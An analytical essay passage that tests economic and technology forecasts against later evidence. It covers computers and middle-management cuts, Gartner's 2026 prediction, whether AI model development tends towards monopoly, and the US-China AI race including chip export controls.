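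Two cases show how far apart the results were. In 1964 a researcher compared several departments of a shoe manufacturer before and after it computerised its merchandising and production planning. The number of clerks fell by 17 percent, but the number of managers rose by more than 22 percent. The opposite happened at a gas distributor that Pinsonneault and Kraemer studied themselves and call Energy Inc. Between 1988 and 1991 it went from 173 middle managers to 155, while its total staff grew from 1,318 to 1,397. If middle managers had kept pace with the rest of the staff, there would have been about 183 of them:

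173 ÷ 1,318 × 1,397 ≈ 183

The review attributes the split to who holds power inside the company. Executives who control computing tend to use it to replace middle managers, who cost money and can withhold or distort information. Middle managers who control it tend to use it to enlarge their departments, since their pay and status depend on how many people they manage. The outcome also depends on what middle managers do. A computer can easily take over the relaying of reports, but not judgement and negotiation, which take up more of a middle manager's job in companies that let them make decisions.

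| | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| Top managers make most other decisions | Large fall in middle managers | Small rise |
| Middle managers make many decisions | Small fall | Large rise |

A study of 110 factories in New Jersey fits this explanation well. Computers at the factory moved decisions down to the people there, while computers at head office moved them up.

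Until 1986, Energy Inc. was a regulated near-monopoly with more than 95 percent of its market, and it already had most of the software it later used to replace managers. It did not replace them until the government deregulated the industry and profits fell. Its executives then gave department heads direct access to production data and laid off the middle managers who had supplied it. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that recession and competition caused the wider cuts of the period, and that computers made them possible.

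That conclusion seems to fit the evidence, but the evidence is thin. Pinsonneault and Kraemer devised the table to reconcile existing studies, so those studies can't test it. They chose Energy Inc. because it was highly centralised and the effect should have been strongest there, and they had no similar company without computers for comparison. The table is also hard to use for forecasting, because a forecaster would need to know who will control computing in each company, and a new chief executive can change that in a week.

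### Knowing the answer or asking the boss

Computers can also move some decisions down to workers and others up to managers within the same company. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2010) uses a model in which workers meet some common problems and some rare ones, and can either learn to solve a problem or ask a manager. Learning costs money and asking uses the manager's time, so it is most efficient for workers to learn the common problems and ask about the rest. When technology makes information easier to get, workers can learn more and ask less. Technology that makes communication easier has the opposite effect.

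A small example shows the difference. Let z be the range of problems a worker learns, from 0 to 1, and suppose that a share (1 − z)² of the problems that come up fall outside that range. Let a be the cost of learning the whole range, h the manager's time per question, and m the cost of a manager. Apart from the worker's wage, each worker then costs the company

a × z + h × m × (1 − z)²

which is lowest when z = 1 − a ÷ (2 × h × m). With a = 0.5, h = 0.5 and m = 1 (all illustrative), workers learn half the range and solve three quarters of the problems that come up. A fall of 20 percent in either cost then has these results:

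| | Problems workers solve themselves | Managers per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 125 |
| Information 20 percent cheaper | 84% | 80 |
| Communication 20 percent cheaper | 61% | 156 |

Making information easier to get cuts the number of managers by more than a third, while making communication easier raises it by a quarter. With easier communication, workers ask more questions but each takes less time, so the number of managers could fall if the mix of problems were different.

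Bloom and colleagues tested the model on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006, their interviewers telephoned plant managers at firms with 100 to 5,000 employees, and 45 percent of the firms took part. The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided up their own tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. The researchers matched the answers with separate data on each firm's technology, which left a sample of up to 949.

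The researchers counted two kinds of software as information technology. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) puts a company's data on production, stock, orders and finance into one system, and computer-aided design and manufacturing software helps workers design and make parts. Plant managers had more freedom from headquarters at firms with ERP. Where workers had design and manufacturing software, they had more freedom from their plant managers, and the plant managers had more people reporting to them. Plant managers had less freedom where firms had data networks, which the researchers counted as communication technology. Workers also had less freedom there, but that result was too weak to distinguish from chance.

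The effects on plant managers were small and uncertain. ERP raised their autonomy by 0.116 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range from about 0.02 to 0.21, and networks lowered it by about the same amount. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if the share of firms with ERP grew by 60 percent, average autonomy would rise by 0.025 standard deviations. They call this substantial because raising the proportion of graduates by a quarter would have a similar effect, but the similarity could equally mean that neither change matters much.

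Most of the results are correlations, and companies that already trust their plant managers may be keener to buy ERP. The researchers partly addressed this by using differences in technology that came from national telephone regulation and from a firm's distance from where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, was founded. These tests supported the same conclusions.

Leavitt and Whisler had treated the computer as one technology that carries information to top management. A plant manager with ERP has the same information as headquarters and less reason to ask for instructions. Klahr and Leavitt had noticed something close to this forty years earlier.

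### Gartner's forecast for 2026

AI can do both jobs. When a new employee asks a language model how to handle a contract instead of asking a manager, the AI works like ERP. A system that summarises every project for the chief executive works more like a network. The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to the same kind of economic model and found that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only assist mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

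On 22 October 2024, the research and consulting company Gartner (2024) made a much more definite forecast than Leavitt and Whisler's. It predicted that through 2026, 20 percent of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, "eliminating more than half of current middle management positions". It expected AI to schedule work, write reports and monitor performance, so each remaining manager could supervise more people. Gartner gave numbers and a deadline, but it gave no probability and didn't define an organisation or a middle manager.

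The definition of "organisations" matters a great deal. Nearly nine in ten American companies with employees have fewer than twenty, and few of these have a layer of middle managers to remove. If the term means all employers, the forecast was practically impossible from the start. Gartner presumably meant large organisations like its clients, but then we need to know how large.

Official employment figures can't settle the question either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies people by occupation, such as marketing manager or financial manager, not by their level in the hierarchy, and it counts many first-line supervisors with the workers they supervise. A company could abolish a layer by changing job titles, and the number of managers would fall even though nobody had left. In 2025 the Bureau projected that management jobs would grow faster than average until 2034, contrary to Gartner's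 forecast, but such projections rely heavily on past trends.

In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, 41 percent of employees said their company had cut management layers. That is twice Gartner's 20 percent, but cutting a layer is a much smaller change than cutting half of all middle managers, and the survey figure doesn't show that AI caused the cuts.

Gallup found that the average number of people reporting to an American manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, an increase of 11 percent. Suppose Gartner was exactly right, and that a fifth of organisations, employing a fifth of all managers, cut half of them. The total would fall by a tenth, and the average team would grow by

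1 ÷ 0.9 − 1 ≈ 11 percent

So the Gallup figure matches the forecast, but it would also match if every employer had cut one manager in ten because of high interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic, so we can't distinguish these explanations from the average alone.

The companies themselves attribute less of the change to AI. In September 2024, a month before Gartner's forecast, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told every large division to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15 percent. He blamed too many meetings and approvals. If the number of non-managers stays the same, that means cutting about 13 percent of managers. Cutting half of them would require doubling the ratio. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, Jassy said they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". Google said in August 2025 that it had cut the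 number of managers in charge of very small teams by 35 percent in a year, but many of them stayed on in other roles. None of these statements is conclusive, because executives may have reasons to play down AI's role, or to exaggerate it to impress investors.

Research on generative AI supports part of the mechanism. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues studied leading open-source programmers, some of whom received free access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those with access spent more of their effort writing code and less managing projects, partly because they worked more on their own. If office workers respond the same way, companies will need less coordination. But these programmers had no boss who could abolish their management role, so the study can't show what executives would do with the time saved.

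Gartner was probably right that large companies would become flatter and that teams would grow. But it also predicted that by the end of 2026 a fifth of large companies would have used AI to remove more than half of their middle managers, and there is no good evidence so far that this has happened. Such a large change would be hard to reconcile with the "relatively little displacement" of workers that Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve described in November.

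The cuts may still come later. Energy Inc. had the software for years before falling profits led it to dismiss anyone. If companies now have AI that could replace managers but see no urgent reason to do so, a recession could bring many of the cuts at once. Predicting when AI will reduce middle management therefore partly requires predicting the business cycle, which economists have rarely been able to do even a year ahead.

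## Monopoly among AI developers

Companies that want to replace their managers with AI have to buy it from a developer, and in 2023 it looked as if the best models might soon have only one seller. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply a market more cheaply than several can. (Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses.) Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition only among models some way behind the best.

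Their forecast was weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests, because they thought the market might settle on "a single, or a small number of, producers" and gave no date. The forecast would fit a market with one firm, which scores 10,000 on the HHI measure of concentration, or one with five equal firms, which scores 2,000.

### Why one developer might win

The argument starts with costs. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more, while answering one more question costs very little. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and then $50 a year to serve each customer. In the first year,

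average cost per customer = $1 billion ÷ number of customers + $50

The average cost per customer is $150 with 10 million customers and $60 with 100 million. The larger developer can charge $100 and make a $4 billion profit, while a smaller rival with an equally good model loses money at that price.

Training also keeps getting more expensive. Korinek and Vipra, in their 2024 revision of the paper, cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. As costs rise, a market of fixed size can support fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the market or training costs will grow faster.

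That uncertainty affects the direction of the forecast as well as its timing. Imagine that all developers together earn $20 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and that each has to spend $2 billion a year to keep up. Ten of them can break even. If training costs triple every year while earnings double, the number after four years is

10 × (2 ÷ 3)⁴ ≈ 2.0

The exact figure is 1.98, so there is room for only one developer. If earnings quadruple every year instead and the cost structure stays the same, there is room for 31.

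Access to compute is the second mechanism. A newcomer needs scarce chips, usually rented from a cloud company that may be developing its own models or have invested in a rival. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), identified three issues that would decide whether only a handful of leading models survived: access to data, access to compute, and the advantage of being first. The CMA's follow-up, *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. It warned that these firms could restrict rivals' access to compute or favour their own models in products that people already use.

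The third mechanism is data from users. A more popular chatbot collects more conversations, which its developer can use to improve it and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this effect real but fairly small, since models improve mainly by other means. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if each batch of data helps much less than the one before.

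The CMA wrote that markets "could tip to a single provider or small number of providers" if they had features such as high returns to data or strong network effects. Regulators therefore knew what to watch for, but the CMA gave no probability that those features would appear.

The fourth mechanism is AI that helps its developer build the next model, which could make a small initial lead grow by itself. This mechanism was a minor part of the argument in 2023 and is now its main defence.

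### The Google memo

A few months before Vipra and Korinek's paper, a Google engineer argued almost the opposite in an internal memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified its writer as Luke Sernau. "Moat" is Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors.

Sernau's evidence came from a few weeks in the spring of 2023. Meta had released its LLaMA model to researchers in February, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. Hobbyists and universities improved it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional numbers instead of the whole model. Training this way cost around $100 for popular model sizes. One university group spent the same amount on a chatbot called Koala, and people preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference in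 more than half of comparisons.

Sernau concluded that secrecy couldn't protect Google or OpenAI, because researchers kept changing employers and anyone could now afford to experiment. He argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. He predicted that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its approach. He named Meta as the one clear winner.

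Vipra and Korinek replied that the cheap models were less impressive than they looked, because later research had found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers could imitate it on common requests but lacked its breadth. Someone also had to pay to develop a powerful model before anyone could adapt it.

Both sides argued from a sound mechanism. Building the best model is expensive and catching up to it costs much less, so a lead can be worth billions and still not last. A forecast of monopoly depends most on how long rivals would take to catch up, which neither side could establish from its argument.

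### Who has led since GPT-4

By November 2024, 16 laboratories had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra acknowledged the "stark contrast" to the market they had described fourteen months earlier, and now predicted that concentration would come later. They took the rise of Elon Musk's xAI into the top three within 17 months of its founding as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market.

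They used a ranking now called Arena, in which people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. A difference of Δ points between two models implies that the higher-ranked one wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Anthropic briefly led this ranking in March 2024, and Google took first place in August. In early November OpenAI was ahead again, 54 points above fourth-placed Anthropic. With that lead, people would prefer OpenAI's answer to Anthropic's only about 58 percent of the time.

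Two years later, the lead was changing hands even faster. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into one index. Anthropic led when Artificial Analysis introduced the index's current version on 27 October 2026. Google took first place the next day (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic led again with a new model (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026; Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

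| Date in 2026 | First place | Second-placed developer |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Anthropic, 58 | OpenAI, 57 |
| 28 October | Google, 59 | Anthropic, 58 |
| 17 November | Anthropic, 65 | OpenAI, about 62 |

First place therefore changed twice in three weeks, although the first change was by a single point and only selected users could try Google's model. The leader also depends on the test. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena, ranks Google first among developers for 9–15 November with 1,526 points, Meta second with 1,511 and Anthropic third with 1,507. OpenAI had no model in the top eight. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI first on a third test, which covers work such as chip design, finance and law.

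Three rankings in one month each had a different leader. A forecast that "one company will have the best model" could be right or wrong depending on the ranking, but none of them suggests a monopoly.

### How far the open models got

The memo looked most accurate in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, compared with $60 for o1, and had built R1 despite American limits on chip exports to China.

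DeepSeek reported that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, though many people took it as the price of a leading model. R1 was strong evidence that methods spread quickly, but weaker evidence that a newcomer could reach the frontier for a few million dollars.

Investors also concluded that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January. By the summer its shares were above their previous level. People were using more AI because it had become cheaper, and developers were still buying as many chips as they could get.

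Open models have not overtaken the best closed ones, however. The research group Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by about a year in late 2024 and by about three months in October 2025. Artificial Analysis measured a gap of 3 points under the previous version of its index and 12 points under the version it introduced in October 2026. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its Chinese developer, Moonshot, had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

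The gap quadrupled because the tests changed, not the models. About 60 percent of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on, so public tests may have made open models look better than they were. The new index also gives more weight to difficult scientific work, where open models are especially weak. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model on one of the nine tests, which measures command-line work. The memo looks much better when ordinary users judge the models. On Arena, the leading Chinese model was 39 points behind Google's, so people would have preferred Google's answer only about 56 percent of the time.

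Sernau was right that no developer could keep a technical lead for long. His stronger claim, that open models would eclipse OpenAI, has not come true, although defenders can point to his qualifiers "eventually" and "unless they change their stance". He also expected Meta to win, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers now make the leading open models.

### Prices, revenue and customers

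Prices fell much as one would expect in a competitive market. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of GPT-4 output by 92 percent in less than 20 months, or nearly 80 percent a year. More recently, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched its earlier flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. The best performance is still expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, more than two and a half times as much as the Anthropic model that led in October.

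Falling prices are compatible with the monopoly theory. Online platforms in the early 2000s also competed fiercely and lost money for years, until most of them failed and the survivors raised their profits. AI developers who expect the same outcome would accept losses now in the hope of winning later. Some smaller developers have already given up. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

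Revenue is harder to reconcile with a lasting first-mover advantage. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $6 billion, and Anthropic's was about $1 billion. In spring 2026, OpenAI reported earning $2 billion a month, equivalent to $24 billion a year, and Anthropic said it had passed $30 billion. OpenAI had lost its lead in little more than a year, though it is unclear exactly when Anthropic overtook it because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently.

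Business customers didn't bring this about mainly by switching suppliers. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns a stake in Anthropic, only 11 percent had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. But Menlo also estimated that companies' spending on access to models had more than doubled in about six months. In a market growing that fast, most of the money is new, so a leading supplier can lose its dominance without losing many customers. Customer loyalty protects its position much better once growth slows.

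Menlo's estimates of business spending allow a rough calculation of concentration:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | 31% |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 12% |

For 2023, the three named companies contribute 50² + 12² + 7² = 2,693 points to the HHI. The remaining 31% of the market could add between almost nothing, if split among many tiny firms, and 961 points, if held by one. For 2025, the named companies contribute 2,770 points and the remaining 12% adds at most 144. The market was highly concentrated in both years by the American standard of 1,800, but it isn't clear whether concentration rose or fell. Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the market leader between the two years.

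These shares are not reliable enough to settle a forecast, because they come from surveys by an investor in one of the companies and leave out consumers. In Korinek and Vipra's broader figures for the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39 percent of all spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Those shares imply an HHI between 2,470 and about 3,050. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier nearly doubles the HHI, to between 4,810 and about 5,390.

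Vipra and Korinek's milder forecast, a small number of producers, is therefore doing well. The natural monopoly has not appeared.

### A monopoly in another layer

Developers compete fiercely, but they all need chips and data centres, which far fewer companies supply. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market in early 2026, which gives that market an HHI of at least 83² = 6,889. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold two-thirds of AI compute, but their combined share doesn't show whether that layer passes the 1,800 threshold, because equal shares would contribute only about 1,480 points.

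Capital spending also suggests that AI development will be concentrated in a few companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $400 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres and the equipment inside them. Few other companies could finance even a quarter of that.

Some companies that rent computers to AI developers also own stakes in them. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI. When an Anthropic model overtakes Google's best, Google loses as a competitor but gains as an investor and supplier. A change in which developer has the best model therefore shifts less power than the rankings suggest.

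Owning the computers doesn't guarantee control over an AI developer either, because a developer that every cloud company wants as a customer has some bargaining power. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, could "strangle" the company. Microsoft gave up that exclusivity in January 2025, and in November OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon.

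Nvidia's later dominance in AI chips does little to show that the monopoly theory was right but applied to the wrong layer. Vipra and Korinek deserve some credit for describing the concentration in chips from the start, but their argument for natural monopoly was about models. Nvidia also already dominated AI chips in 2023, so predicting that it would continue to do so didn't require the theory.

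Choosing the layer afterwards also makes success too easy. Suppose that an industry has five layers and each has an independent 30 percent chance of looking like a monopoly at any given time. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Someone who predicts a monopoly "somewhere in AI" will then usually be right, even with no understanding of the industry.

### When AI does the research

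Defenders of the theory can better reply that the decisive mechanism has only just started to operate. In what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop, a laboratory with better internal models makes faster progress on the next one and pulls away from its competitors, unless further progress becomes much harder. In the extreme case, a laboratory whose model could improve itself without human help would leave the others far behind. Past changes in which laboratory led would then be a poor guide to what comes next.

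But the feedback loop doesn't by itself put rivals further behind in time. If two laboratories follow the same path six months apart, the follower gets the same help from AI that the leader got six months earlier. The delay stays at six months, but the difference in ability grows as progress speeds up. A six-month lead is a factor of about 1.4 in ability if ability doubles every year, and a factor of 2⁶ = 64 if it doubles every month.

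A 64-fold advantage could well be decisive, especially if the leader used it to buy up chips or win over nearly all customers. It would be less decisive if rivals could copy the leader's methods or buy access to its best model for their own research. Using the theory to predict a monopoly therefore requires forecasting how fast AI research will accelerate and how much the leader can keep to itself.

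In late 2026 the three leading laboratories gave different accounts of how much AI was speeding up their research. Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that its agents could finish 46 percent of assigned research tasks that take a person two to four hours, twice the March figure. Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

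These are the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models. A share of the work is also not the same as an increase in speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

The remaining human work would limit everything else, as it does in Trammell and Patel's theory of wages. But Anthropic's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so a calculation based on August's figures may soon be out of date.

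The public rankings show little sign that any laboratory is pulling away. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leader's margin over the next developer grew from 1 point to 3 between late October and mid-November, but that could easily reflect who had released a model most recently. Google's record is stronger evidence against a runaway lead. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company had gone more than seven months without releasing a new closed model above its smaller Flash class. At the end of September it released one that scored 23 points higher than its predecessor, and four weeks later it was in first place. If the feedback loop were already strong, a laboratory that had fallen that far behind should have found it very hard to catch up.

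However, these rankings include only models that developers let outsiders test. If a company kept its best model for its own researchers, its real lead could grow for months while its place in the rankings stayed the same or fell.

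## The United States, China and government control of AI

The leading AI developer in late 2026 was American, whichever company it was. In 2018 the bestseller *AI Superpowers* had argued, with good reasons, that China would catch up with the United States in AI and might well pass it. Its author, Kai-Fu Lee, was a computer scientist who had run Google's business in China before becoming an investor in Chinese start-ups.

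Yin (2020), in *Book review*, explains that Lee thought an AI superpower needed determined entrepreneurs, plenty of data, trained AI engineers and a helpful government. He did not think it needed many geniuses. Lee (2018), in *The Four Waves of A.I.*, compared deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, with electricity. In his view, the great discovery had already been made, and the remaining work was to apply it to loans, factories and cars. That work favours a country with many competent engineers over one with a few brilliant researchers.

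Lee gave rough numbers for this in the Council on Foreign Relations talk *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. He estimated that Americans outnumbered Chinese by about ten to one among the world's thousand or so best AI experts, but that China would have more ordinary engineers. China also had three to four times as many users as the United States, and each produced three to four times as much data because people there used their phones to pay, travel and order food. Multiplying the number of users by the data per user, Lee concluded that a Chinese company would collect about ten times as much data as a similar American one.

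In the book, he divided AI into four kinds and estimated how capability was split between the two countries in 2018, and how it would be split five years later:

| Kind of AI | China : US in 2018 | China : US in 2023, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Internet (recommendations, advertising) | 50 : 50 | 60 : 40 |
| Business (loans, medical diagnosis) | 10 : 90 | 30 : 70 |
| Perception (speech, faces) | 60 : 40 | 80 : 20 |
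| Autonomous (cars, robots) | 10 : 90 | 50 : 50 |

If all four kinds count equally, China's share rises from 32.5 to 55 percent and it takes the lead. If business AI counts for half and the other three share the rest, China reaches only about 47 percent. Who would be ahead in 2023 therefore depends on how the four kinds are weighted, even if every number in the table is accepted.

Lee's readers also disagreed about the date. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reports him predicting that China's business AI could overtake America's in as few as two years. Pressman and Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, took the book to mean within a decade. The earlier deadline passed in 2020, and the later one is still open.

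### The breakthrough Lee did not expect

Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was assuming no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, and he admitted that this might be false. If another breakthrough did come, he expected the United States to lead. He thought one was possible in the next ten years but had no idea how likely, since AI had produced only one in 62 years.

It had probably already happened in June 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and it doesn't clearly fit any of the four rows in Lee's table.

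His conditional forecast therefore did better than the one people remember. Suppose a reader in 2018 gave China a 70 percent chance of passing the United States without a breakthrough, a 10 percent chance with one, and thought a breakthrough as likely as not. (The numbers are illustrative.) The overall chance is then

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

Language models also made Lee's kind of data less valuable. They learn mostly from text, much of which American companies can also collect from the public internet. Lee had made the comparison between data and oil famous by calling China the Saudi Arabia of data. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding, a political scientist, discusses why data may not be like oil. Barrels of oil are interchangeable, but bicycle rental records don't help train a model to write code.

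More data is also expensive to use. The number of calculations needed to train a language model is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens measure the amount of training text. Ten times as much text needs ten times as much compute for a model of the same size. But researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a developer should increase the size of the model and the amount of text in about equal proportion. Making good use of ten times the text then takes 10 × 10 = 100 times the compute. Even if Lee's tenfold advantage had applied to text, it would have been worth little to a company that couldn't buy the chips.

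Lee soon had this problem himself. In 2023 he founded a model developer, 01.AI, which stocked up on Nvidia chips ahead of an American export ban. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying "we squeeze everything we can from the compute available". In January 2025 the company gave up training trillion-parameter models in favour of smaller ones, according to TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025).

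That same month, a profile of Lee in The Wire China called China's progress in generative AI "notably underwhelming" and put its AI sector at a quarter the size of America's. Then DeepSeek released R1. By March, Lee said that the gap, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to three months in some areas (The News International's *China's AI gap with US shrinks to three months*). China had moved in the direction he predicted, but it was still behind at the end of 2026, well after the five years in his table had passed.

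Kai-Fu Lee's ranking of industries has held up better than his overall forecast. VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment* reports that in October 2025 he expected China to dominate consumer applications and robot manufacturing within years, while the United States kept a large lead in business AI and research. These expectations are close to those in the rows of his 2018 table.

### Inventing AI and using it

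Lee and Ding both think that using AI matters more than inventing it. "We're in a global race to see who can implement faster," Lee said in Fortune's *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (2018). They disagree about whether China is good at using AI.

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has many uses, and depends on further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only after people had reorganised factories and built washing machines. Ding argues that countries rise by spreading such technologies through the whole economy. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States grew faster than Britain and Germany, and he attributes this less to breakthroughs in electricity or chemicals than to the adoption of machine tools and interchangeable parts in almost every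 industry.

By that standard, Lee focused on exceptions. Ding accepts that China is excellent at mobile payments and high-speed rail, but finds that most of its businesses are slow to adopt digital technology. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate, and most firms would get AI through cloud services. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to information technology, 67 places below the United States. It also had fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, despite graduating more students in science and engineering.

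The two theories therefore lead to different forecasts. If a Chinese company released the world's best model tomorrow, Lee's theory would look much stronger, but Ding's would be unaffected because it depends on whether ordinary companies use AI and become more productive. That takes decades to see, and Ding gives no date. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Ding (2023) said that his argument had less bearing on other ways in which technology gives a state influence, such as prestige. His theory offers little help in judging how much a two-year lead in AI would matter in a war.

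His evidence was also already becoming outdated when he wrote. He cited China's use of industrial robots as a sign of slow adoption, but by 2024 China was installing more than half of the world's new industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published by the same congressional commission, argues that China's open AI models reinforce its industrial dominance, while the leading American laboratories have bet on superior hardware. If that is right, Ding may be correct about the mechanism but wrong about which country it favours.

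### Denying China the chips

Once compute was the bottleneck, American officials could act on it through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs the best AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a Dutch company builds the machines for making them. The theory behind American export controls is that China cannot soon replace this supply chain, so restricting access to it can keep Chinese AI behind.

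The controls have changed repeatedly since 2022:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then made versions with slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | The controls were extended to those versions, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| April to August 2025 | The government stopped H20 sales, then allowed them again for a share of the revenue |
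| December 2025 | President Trump agreed to exports of the much stronger H200 for 25 percent of the revenue |
| November 2026 | Advanced chips came to need a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

The December 2025 decision, listed in the timeline of Preface's *Executive Briefing*, shows a weakness in using the theory to forecast. Even if chips determine who leads, someone predicting China's position in 2026 would have had to predict American trade policy, which reversed twice in 2025.

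The November 2026 rule closed a large gap. Chinese developers could not import the best Nvidia chips but could rent them abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost that access completely. This is some of the most direct evidence that chips matter to Chinese developers, though it is one company's guess about its own future. The rule took effect on 19 November, so by early December it was too soon to see any result.

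The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Epoch AI put it at four months in early 2026, down from an average of seven in recent years, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposts news. In testimony to a House committee that April, the China specialist Chan described Chinese models as "several months or more" behind. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that the gap shrank from up to five years to a few months.

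It is tempting to conclude that the controls failed, but the number of months is a poor measure of what they do. Let effective compute be the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. If a follower always has a fixed fraction of the leader's effective compute, then

lag in years = log(leader's advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If the leader has a fivefold advantage and growth is tenfold a year, the follower is 0.70 years, or about eight months, behind. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the lag halves to about four months, even though the leader's advantage is still fivefold.

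Chinese developers have also found ways to manage with fewer good chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a system Huawei designed to link up to 8,192 of its own chips into one computer. DeepSeek worked on more efficient training. American companies have accused Chinese rivals of training their models on the answers of American models, which would let a developer benefit from chips it doesn't have.

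Chan attributes China's shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. He compares Alibaba's plan to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone, which is about four and a half times as much per year. Much of that difference would remain even if every export control were lifted.

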